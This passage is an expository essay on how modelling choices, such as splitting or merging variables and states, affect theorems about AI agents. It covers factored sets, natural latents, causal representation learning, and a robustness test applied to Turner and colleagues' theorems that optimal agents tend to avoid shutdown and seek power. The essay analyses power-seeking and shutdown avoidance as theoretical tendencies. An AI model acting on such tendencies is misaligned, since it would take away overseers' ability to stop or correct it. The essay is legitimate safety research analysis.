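4. Z varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history but not in X's, so X comes before Y.

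A noisy channel would produce these numbers. The first bit, X, is 1 with probability 0.9, the channel flips it with probability 0.9, and the result is the second bit, Y. X and the flip are the basic facts, and Y is computed from them. Garrabrant sees this as a way to infer which concepts are more primitive, as well as which events are earlier.

The same reasoning can choose between two encodings of the button and the coin. Suppose the agent presses the button (D) 30% of the time and the coin lands heads (H) 90% of the time, whether or not the agent presses. D is then independent of H, but A = D xor H is 1 in 90% of cases without a press and in 10% of cases with one. It follows that D and H both come before A, which makes A the derived variable. If pressing the button turned the coin over, D would be independent of A instead, and H would be the derived variable. This improves on the test for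 exact transformations, which treated the two encodings symmetrically. However, the reasoning fails for an optimal agent, because that agent always presses and H and A then carry the same information.

### When independence is a coincidence

A program could also produce the table by choosing the second bit, Y, first. It would set Y to 1 with probability 0.18, then set X to 1 with probability 1/2 if Y is 1 and 81/82 if Y is 0. The probabilities in the table would be exactly the same as before, even though this program actually chooses Y first.

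Garrabrant's method rules this program out because the program makes X and Z independent only when its probabilities happen to have particular values. If we lower 81/82, which is about 98.8%, to 98%, the bits match in 15% of cases when X is 0 and 10% when X is 1, so X and Z are no longer independent. In the noisy channel, X and the flip stay independent whatever their probabilities. The method therefore assumes that independence in the data comes from the structure of the process and not from particular probability values, much like the faithfulness assumption behind causal graphs.

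Some coincidences are common, and a modeller's choice of variables can create them. Let X be "taller than the median" and Y be "older than the median". Each is true of half the population by definition, so X xor Y is independent of X and also of Y, however X and Y are related. The method then implies both that height comes before age and that age comes before height. No factored set fits, so the modeller can at least see the failure. Choosing other cutoffs would usually remove the coincidence. Garrabrant told Filan, in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, that neither his framework nor the one based on causal graphs properly handles round probabilities such as one half, though people often assign them when they have no reason to favour either outcome. He has suggested adding symmetries to the theory, but had only a sketch of how this would work.

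The method also takes the list of worlds as given. Garrabrant describes them as "observably distinct", so a modeller has to decide which observations to treat as different. The proof still works if the modeller adds detail to the worlds, because X, Y and Z are still variables with the same probabilities. Extra detail can show that no factored set fits the data, but it can't reverse the order. Merging worlds is riskier, because X or Y may no longer be definable.

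The choice of which trials to pool can matter more. Suppose half the trials come from the noisy channel above, and the other half come from a channel where the first bit is 1 half the time and the channel flips it only 10% of the time. In the pooled data, 61% of the 1s and 23% of the 0s are flipped. X and the flip are now dependent, so we can't infer an order, even though X comes first in every trial.

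### Independence that comes from structure

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds the theory in a form that is easier to compare with causal graphs. A factored space is a set of worlds, each of which is a list of values, one for each factor. A probability distribution factorizes over the space if the factors are independent under it, so we can think of them as separate sources of randomness. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

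The definition also covers independence given a third variable. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if their histories given each value of Z do not overlap. For example, if we learn that two coin tosses had the same result, we can infer either result from the other, so each coin's history given this fact includes both tosses.

The main theorem is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are independent given Z in every distribution that factorizes. The "only if" half is easier, because variables that draw on separate sources of randomness can't carry information about each other. The proof of the other half uses the fact that independence is a polynomial equation in the probabilities. A polynomial that is zero throughout some small region is zero everywhere, so independence that holds under every small change to the probabilities must come from the structure.

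For example, if we toss two fair coins, the first result is independent of whether the results match. This independence is a coincidence that depends on the second coin being exactly fair, and it disappears if that coin lands heads 51% of the time. (The paper biases the first coin by mistake, which would leave the independence intact.) The two tosses are independent of each other no matter how biased the coins are.

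Encryption deliberately produces a similar coincidence. If a program xors each bit of a message with a fair random bit, the encrypted text is statistically independent of the message but not structurally independent of it, because the program computes the text from the message. A system designed to hide its structure would mislead a method that infers structure from independence.

Unlike causal graphs, factored spaces can include variables that determine one another. In the version of the cholesterol example where the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, the HDL and LDL levels add no information about the disease once we know the total, and the total adds none once we know the two levels. By the rules for reading a causal graph, these two facts would imply that cholesterol and heart disease are unrelated, so no graph can represent both facts and the real connection, but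 a factored space can. Causal abstraction puts the total and its components in separate models with a map between them, whereas a factored space can include them all in one model.

The theorem describes what follows from a factorization but does not determine which factorization is correct. Every distribution has a trivial model with a single factor. Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to build a factored space from any causal graph, with a separate factor for each variable under each combination of its causes' values. In the fitness app, the step count would get one factor for active users and another for sedentary ones. A modeller who builds a space this way chooses its variables when drawing the graph.

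Garrabrant's framework also makes a philosophical assumption, that a variable is nothing more than the information it carries. Two variables that always match are therefore the same variable. Garrabrant told Filan that his main disagreement with the tradition of causal graphs is over whether variables are real. His assumption is a drawback for some safety questions. If a shutdown button and the signal it sends have always matched in the data, we can't ask which one the agent responds to. They become two variables only when the set of worlds includes one where somebody has cut the wire between them.

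Other limits are mathematical. The main results require a finite set of worlds, and some variables on infinite sets have no smallest history. For example, given an endless sequence of bits, we can answer "Are there finitely many 1s?" even if we ignore any finite number of bits at the start, so no particular bit is necessary. In the 2021 paper, Garrabrant also left open whether a program could always decide if an order follows from a given list of independences.

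### Variables that two observers must share

A safety requirement about "the user's opinions" is hard to enforce if an AI system's model of the user contains no such variable. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one observer can be sure that a concept is available in another's model. Their observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables, meaning variables that neither observes directly. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

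- Mediation: once we know the latent variable, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature roughly meets both conditions for two separate regions of a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer in either region gives the same reading, and once we know the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one region give us almost no information about those in the other.

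Suppose that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, it can be read from X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is part of the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Bob's variable captures all of that shared information because it satisfies mediation, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, suppose that Alice's variable is a function of any variable Bob might use. He could use X₁ or X₂, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both observers use natural latent variables, each variable determines the other, and the two differ only in how their values are labeled.

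Exact natural latent variables are rare, so the theorem has an approximate version. It measures errors in bits of uncertainty, where the result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit. The uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable once we know Bob's is at most

mediation error + 2 × redundancy error,

where the mediation error belongs to Bob's variable and the redundancy error to Alice's.

In the paper's example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. All biases are equally likely beforehand. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent once we know it. The side that came up more often in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority. Its redundancy error is about 0.058 bits, so once we know the bias, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority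 can remain. This is roughly the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question when we are 98.4% sure of the answer. A more careful version of the proof halves the bound.

This bound is an average, so individual cases can be worse. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, which make up 6% of all coins. For the fairest of these, knowing the bias hardly helps to predict the majority. Similarly, a concept could translate well between a person and an AI system on average but badly in the unusual situations that matter most for safety. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that observers would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which variables.

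The theory assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that they divide what they observe into those parts in the same way. The result can depend on this division. Suppose two nearby weather stations each have an accurate thermometer and barometer, and that temperature and pressure are independent. If X₁ is one station's readings and X₂ is the other's, the natural latent variable is the temperature together with the pressure. If the same readings are divided so that X₁ is both thermometer readings and X₂ is both barometer readings, the two parts are independent and the only natural latent variable is a constant. Re-encoding one part on its own, such as by converting one station's readings to other units, does not change the result, but a re-encoding that mixes the parts can.

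Dividing observations by time would cause a problem for the recommender that influences its users' opinions. If X₁ is a user's clicks in January and X₂ is their clicks in June, a natural latent variable can include only what we can work out from each month's clicks alone. It may therefore exclude an opinion that the recommender changed in March, which is the opinion its designers are worried about.

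### Recovering hidden variables from data

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to recover hidden causal variables from raw data such as the pixels of an image. A typical theorem in the field is that, under certain assumptions, the data determine the hidden variables up to some class of re-encodings.

Without such assumptions, the class is too large to be useful. Imagine a ball on a screen whose horizontal and vertical positions are independent and follow the same bell curve around the centre. Its positions along the two diagonals are also independent, as are its distance and direction from the centre. Watching the ball, however long, cannot show which pair of variables the process used. If the ball is instead equally likely to be anywhere on a square screen, its two diagonal positions are dependent, because a ball at the far end of one diagonal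 must be near the middle of the other. When the observations are linear combinations of independent hidden variables, at most one of which follows a bell curve, a standard method recovers those variables up to their order and scale. Independence alone is not enough to recover them when the observations can be any smooth function of the hidden variables.

Causal variables usually depend on one another, so researchers often add data from experiments that each change a single hidden variable. With enough of these experiments and some technical conditions, the theorems show that every variable can be recovered up to reordering the variables and renaming their values, which are harmless changes. If the experiments only adjust how a variable depends on its causes, without removing that dependence, some of the theorems show only that the variable can be recovered up to a mixture with those causes.

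The method assumes that each experiment changed exactly one variable, so the variables it recovers depend on the equipment. If one motor moves the ball sideways and another moves it up and down, we recover its horizontal and vertical positions. If the motors push along the diagonals, we recover its positions along the diagonals instead. This may be a reasonable way to choose the variables, because two encodings that preserve every outcome can still differ on what counts as an intervention.

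### How much of the choice is left

The sceptics are right that all of these methods still depend on someone's choices. But a method can help by replacing one choice with another that is easier to settle. An engineer can inspect the equipment to find out whether a motor moves the ball sideways, or whether a sensor can distinguish two signals. Inspection won't show whether "the user's opinions" are one variable or five, and Woodward's criteria for good variables leave a lot of room for judgement in such cases. A method helps less when the new choice is as open to dispute as the one it replaced, such as how to divide a user's behaviour into two parts.

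People can sometimes check a method's assumptions against data or by experiment, so the sceptics go too far when they also argue that the only way is to look at its results in cases where the right answer is already known. In the example of height and age, the data contradict the assumption that there are no coincidences, and nobody has to judge whether the variables look right. An experimenter could also test the inferred order of the two bits by setting the first one and checking whether the second changes.

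The sceptics' argument is stronger when it comes to meaning. Deriving a variable doesn't establish what it represents. A natural latent variable behind a user's clicks in two parts of an app might be the user's political opinions, or equally their age or native language. If the safety requirement is about opinions, somebody has to check that the variable represents opinions, just as they would for a variable that a person had chosen. The sceptics recommend defining each variable in plain language, having people label samples to see whether the measurements fit the definition, and publishing the labelling procedure along with the code. They take as their example the physician John Snow, who investigated cholera in London in 1854 by going door to door to find out which company supplied each house with water.

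## How to test whether a result survives re-encoding

Every method of finding variables leaves some choices to people, so a modeller who proves a theorem about an agent should check how much the conclusion depends on those choices. This means describing the same situation in other ways and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

### A procedure in five steps

1. State the conclusion without using the model's own variables, as far as possible. "The agent will press the button" is about the world. "The agent has an incentive to control A" is about a variable that the modeller invented, so it has no meaning in a model without A.
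2. Decide which re-encodings are admissible, and give reasons, before looking at any results. At a minimum, a new encoding must leave the agent with the same options, information and payoffs. For example, a modeller may split the fitness app's step count into exact numbers only if the app receives exact numbers.
3. Apply each kind of change: split variables or values, merge them, change coordinates, change a variable's role, and move the boundary between the agent and its environment.
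4. Check that someone could carry out the interventions that the conclusion relies on in each new encoding. The formal standard for this is an exact transformation between the two models.
5. Record whether the conclusion stays true, needs translating, becomes false, becomes uninformative or has no translation. If it becomes false, look for an extra assumption that restores it.

### Trying it on power-seeking

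Many alignment researchers expect agents with very different goals to seek power, because power is useful for most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about this tendency. A much simplified version of these theorems shows how the procedure works.

An agent can go left, where it shuts down, or right, where it keeps running and chooses between two other end states. It cares only about which end state it reaches, but nobody knows which it prefers, so the modeller draws a reward for each of the three independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is best with probability 2/3. Stated without the model's variables, the conclusion is that an agent with unknown goals will probably avoid shutdown.

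Now suppose that the machine has a light on its case, and that an agent going left can choose whether the light is red, green or blue when it shuts down. A modeller who records the colour has three shutdown states instead of one. If their rewards are independent too, going left is best with probability 3/5, and the conclusion is false. The ranking of left and right by Turner and colleagues' measure of power also reverses. Here, that measure is the average reward of the best reachable end state. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, it rises from 1/2 to 3/4 on the left and stays at 2/3 on the right.

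The other changes have various effects:

| Description | Probability that going right is best |
|---|---|
| Original | 2/3 |
| Shutdown split by colour, with independent rewards | 2/5 |
| Shutdown split by colour, with one shared reward | 2/3 |
| The two running states merged, with one new reward | 1/2 |
| The two running states merged, keeping the better reward | 2/3 |
| States renamed, or described in new coordinates | 2/3 |
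| Designers choose the rewards | Undefined |

The last row changes a variable's role. If the reward function is the designers' decision instead of a chance event, the model defines no probability until somebody specifies how designers choose.

Moving the boundary between agent and environment affects whether the colours count as separate states. Suppose a filter turns the camera image black and white before the rest of the software uses it. The agent observes one shutdown state if the filter is part of the environment, and three if the filter is part of the agent.

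Drawing independent rewards assumes that someone could change the reward for a red light without changing the reward for a green one. That assumption fails the check on interventions if the reward program receives only the black-and-white image. The three states must then share a reward, and the probability is 2/3 wherever the modeller draws the boundary.

### What the theorems assume

Turner and colleagues' theorems hold even when rewards are not independent. They take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions make each action optimal. One action "tends to" be optimal compared with another if, for every original reward function, it is optimal in at least as many shuffled versions. With rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for the three end states, there are six versions, and going right is optimal in four of them. The theorems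 also cover rewards drawn independently from a single distribution, because shuffling those rewards leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

Shuffling makes the result sensitive to splitting. Suppose the three shutdown states each have a reward of 3, and the two running states have rewards of 2 and 1. This agent doesn't care about the light. There are 20 ways to arrange these rewards among the states, and in 18 of them the agent does care about the light, because the shutdown states no longer have equal rewards. In those 18, the top reward is available on both sides. Going left is strictly better in the other two, and going right is never strictly better, so more arrangements favor left than right.

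The theorems apply to optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. One holds however much the agent discounts the future, but it requires one option's possible futures to include a relabelled copy of the other's. Another covers agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. It applies more widely because it compares only the states or cycles where the agent could end up. It implies that these agents tend not to end up in any given resting state, such as shutdown, when others are available.

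Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that many real tasks are only partly observable. They also acknowledge that some shuffled versions of a reward function may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

Some re-encodings are harmless. For example, Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a lemma showing that unreachable states do not affect the probability that an action is optimal.

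### Are the states up to the modeller?

A forum user called ofer objected that the results depend on arbitrary choices about how states are defined. Suppose a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, different sequences of actions never lead to the same state. The diagram of possible futures then becomes a regularly branching tree in which every state has equal power.

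Turner once agreed that the theorems depend on subjective choices, but rejects this view in *MDPs are not subjective* (an MDP is a Markov decision process). When engineers build an agent, they decide what information it receives and what actions it can take. These decisions, together with how the environment works, fix the states. For Turner, whether being caught by the red ghost in *Pac-Man* counts as an enormous number of different end states is a factual question about what the agent receives, and the answer is no. If the answer were yes, optimal policies really would tend to die at once.

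Commenting on a forum version of *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, a reader objects that the subjective choice has only moved to the design of the agent. Turner replies that there need not be a single correct design. To predict what will happen, Turner proposes considering the designs that engineers might use, assigning probabilities to the reward functions that each might have, and applying the theorems to each case. Turner finds it plausible that the choice of design will matter little in practice, but does not claim to have shown this.

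This reply works well for existing systems, because people can inspect their inputs. It is less helpful for systems that nobody has designed yet. It also does not settle how agents value states they can tell apart.

Thorstad (2026) focuses on that problem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as ones in which the agent counts sheep. Once an agent enters Dreamland, it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then engineers could remove the danger by giving agents a Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad is sympathetic to this answer, but points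 out that it gives up the style of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

Turner's point about inputs does not resolve this dilemma, because Dreamland is a real change to the environment, not a new description of the old one. The answer about similar states is more plausible, but it applies to both sides, since an agent's many ways of staying active may also be much alike. If the agent cares only about whether it is running, there is one kind of outcome on each side, and the probability falls to 1/2.

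Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling rewards. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. If we shuffle those values between the outcomes, robbery gets the higher value in half of the arrangements. If blackmail and murder are also options, valued at −150 and −500, a crime gets the highest value in three-quarters of the arrangements. Adding crimes to the list does not make this person more likely to commit one. Thorstad argues that the same holds for a capable agent that has learned its values from reasonable, if imperfect, training. This is a good objection to treating the count as a probability, though it assumes that training worked fairly well.

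### A version that survives splitting

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) compares several definitions of power. Under the simplest, one position gives more power than another if it allows everything the other allows and something else. An agent then does at least as well in the more powerful position whatever its goals are, so this part of the result does not depend on counting.

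An agent that keeps running can often still shut down later. Suppose shutdown is also available on the right, and the agent picks at random when both sides are equally good. With independent rewards, it goes right with probability 5/6. Splitting shutdown into three colours, all available on both sides, lowers this to 7/10, but it stays above 1/2 however many colours there are. The conclusion that the agent probably goes right therefore survives this re-encoding.

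Merging outcomes can bring a situation into this form. In Turner and colleagues' version of *Pac-Man*, the game-over screen shows the final position, so dying now and dying later are different end states. If the modeller merges all the game-over screens, a player who avoids the ghost can still reach every outcome available to a player who dies at once. Splitting outcomes by time does the opposite. If "shut down now" and "shut down later" are separate outcomes, an agent that keeps running can no longer reach every outcome that shutting down allows, and it might care only about stopping immediately.

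Tarsney accepts that real options seldom meet such a strict condition, because most choices close off some possibilities. He expects power to predict behaviour better when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Whether an agent has that ability also depends on which outcomes the model lists. An agent that can choose freely among three end states has absolute power in a model with only those states, but not in one that also records the position of every air molecule.

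### Robustness in biology and statistics

Biologists and statisticians have faced the same difficulty. In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that each simplify it differently. If the models give similar results, those results probably don't depend on the details of any one simplification. Levins used three models to argue that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a broad range of conditions.

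Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the models may all share a false assumption. Agreement guarantees that a conclusion is true only if at least one of the models is true, and modellers rarely know whether one is. The objection applies to the table of power-seeking results, where four rows agree on 2/3 but all assume that the agent chooses optimally.

The natural response is to vary the shared assumption. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with an astronomical number of actions and five end states, two on the left and three on the right. Two of the end states on the right each require one specific action, which an agent exploring at random will almost certainly never find. With independent rewards, an optimal agent goes right with probability 3/5. An agent that knows of only the other three end states, two of which are on the left, goes left with probability 2/3.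 The conclusion therefore depends on optimality, and the objection is correct in this case.

Statisticians use a related method called multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues named in 2016. Researchers often have several reasonable ways to prepare their data. They run the analysis on all of them and report every result. Suppose five people with the fitness app take 7,000, 9,000, 9,000, 9,000 and 21,000 steps a day, and five people without it take 6,000, 8,000, 8,000, 11,000 and 12,000. The researchers can choose among three measures, and can leave out the reading of 21,000 as a probable error:

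| Measure (app / no app) | All readings | Without the highest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 11,000 / 9,000 | 8,500 / 9,000 |
| Share with at least 9,000 | 80% / 40% | 75% / 40% |
| Share with at least 10,000 | 20% / 40% | 0% / 40% |

The app group does better in three of the six analyses. The result depends on the cutoff, and for the average it depends on a single reading, which researchers could check.

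Counting analyses, like counting end states, gives a result that depends on how finely the options are split. Three out of six therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance that the app works. Adding cutoffs of 8,500, 8,700 and 8,900 gives six more analyses that all favour the app, which raises the total to nine out of twelve without any new evidence.

### What machine-checked proofs add

A proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, would accept both a proof that going right is best with probability 2/3 and a proof that going left is best with probability 3/5. The theorems don't contradict each other, because they assume different numbers of shutdown states.

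Writing a proof in this form still helps with the test. The modeller has to state every assumption, including that rewards are independent, and can then weaken one and see which steps fail. She can also prove invariance itself, for example by showing that splitting an end state into any number of copies with the same reward leaves the probability unchanged. That proof would cover infinitely many re-encodings, too many to check one by one.

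A proof checker cannot check whether a definition matches its name. In Nayebi's model of corrigibility, the penalty for disabling the off switch is always zero because of how the model defines shutdown, and a proof checker would accept that definition. The modeller can catch some errors of this kind by trying to prove that each part of the model has an effect. Here she would try to prove that at least one action incurs the penalty, and would fail.

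Other questions have to be answered by examining the system, because a proof cannot establish that a real machine has one shutdown state, that its reward program ignores the light, or that the admissible re-encodings include the ones that matter.

### Choosing the class of re-encodings

One objection to this test is that deciding which re-encodings to allow is itself a modelling choice. Almost every conclusion survives if only renaming is allowed, but almost none does if every re-encoding is allowed. Unrestricted maps can even match an untrained network to an algorithm.

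The same difficulty affects attempts to be neutral about goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates it with the problem of drawing a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inside the circle depends on how one draws it:

- Choosing both endpoints at random gives 1/3.
- Choosing the distance from the centre at random gives 1/2.
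- Choosing the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4.

The post concludes that there is no correct answer without more information about the process that generates the chord.

This problem remains even when the list of outcomes is fixed. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 expects a value of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 expects 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the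 second, so it prefers the second. Predicting the choice requires knowing which kind of agent is more common.

The objection is therefore correct, but the test is still useful. People can defend a class of re-encodings with facts about the system, such as what its sensors record and what its reward program can distinguish. Without these facts, the test can at least identify what people disagree about.

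In the example of the coloured light, let c be the probability that the agent's goals ignore the colour. With three colours, going right is best with probability

2c/3 + 2(1 − c)/5,

which exceeds 1/2 if c is greater than 3/8. If c is at least 3/4, going right remains the better bet however many colours there are. Two researchers who disagree about whether to split the shutdown state can therefore argue about c instead, and experiments on trained agents could help to estimate it.
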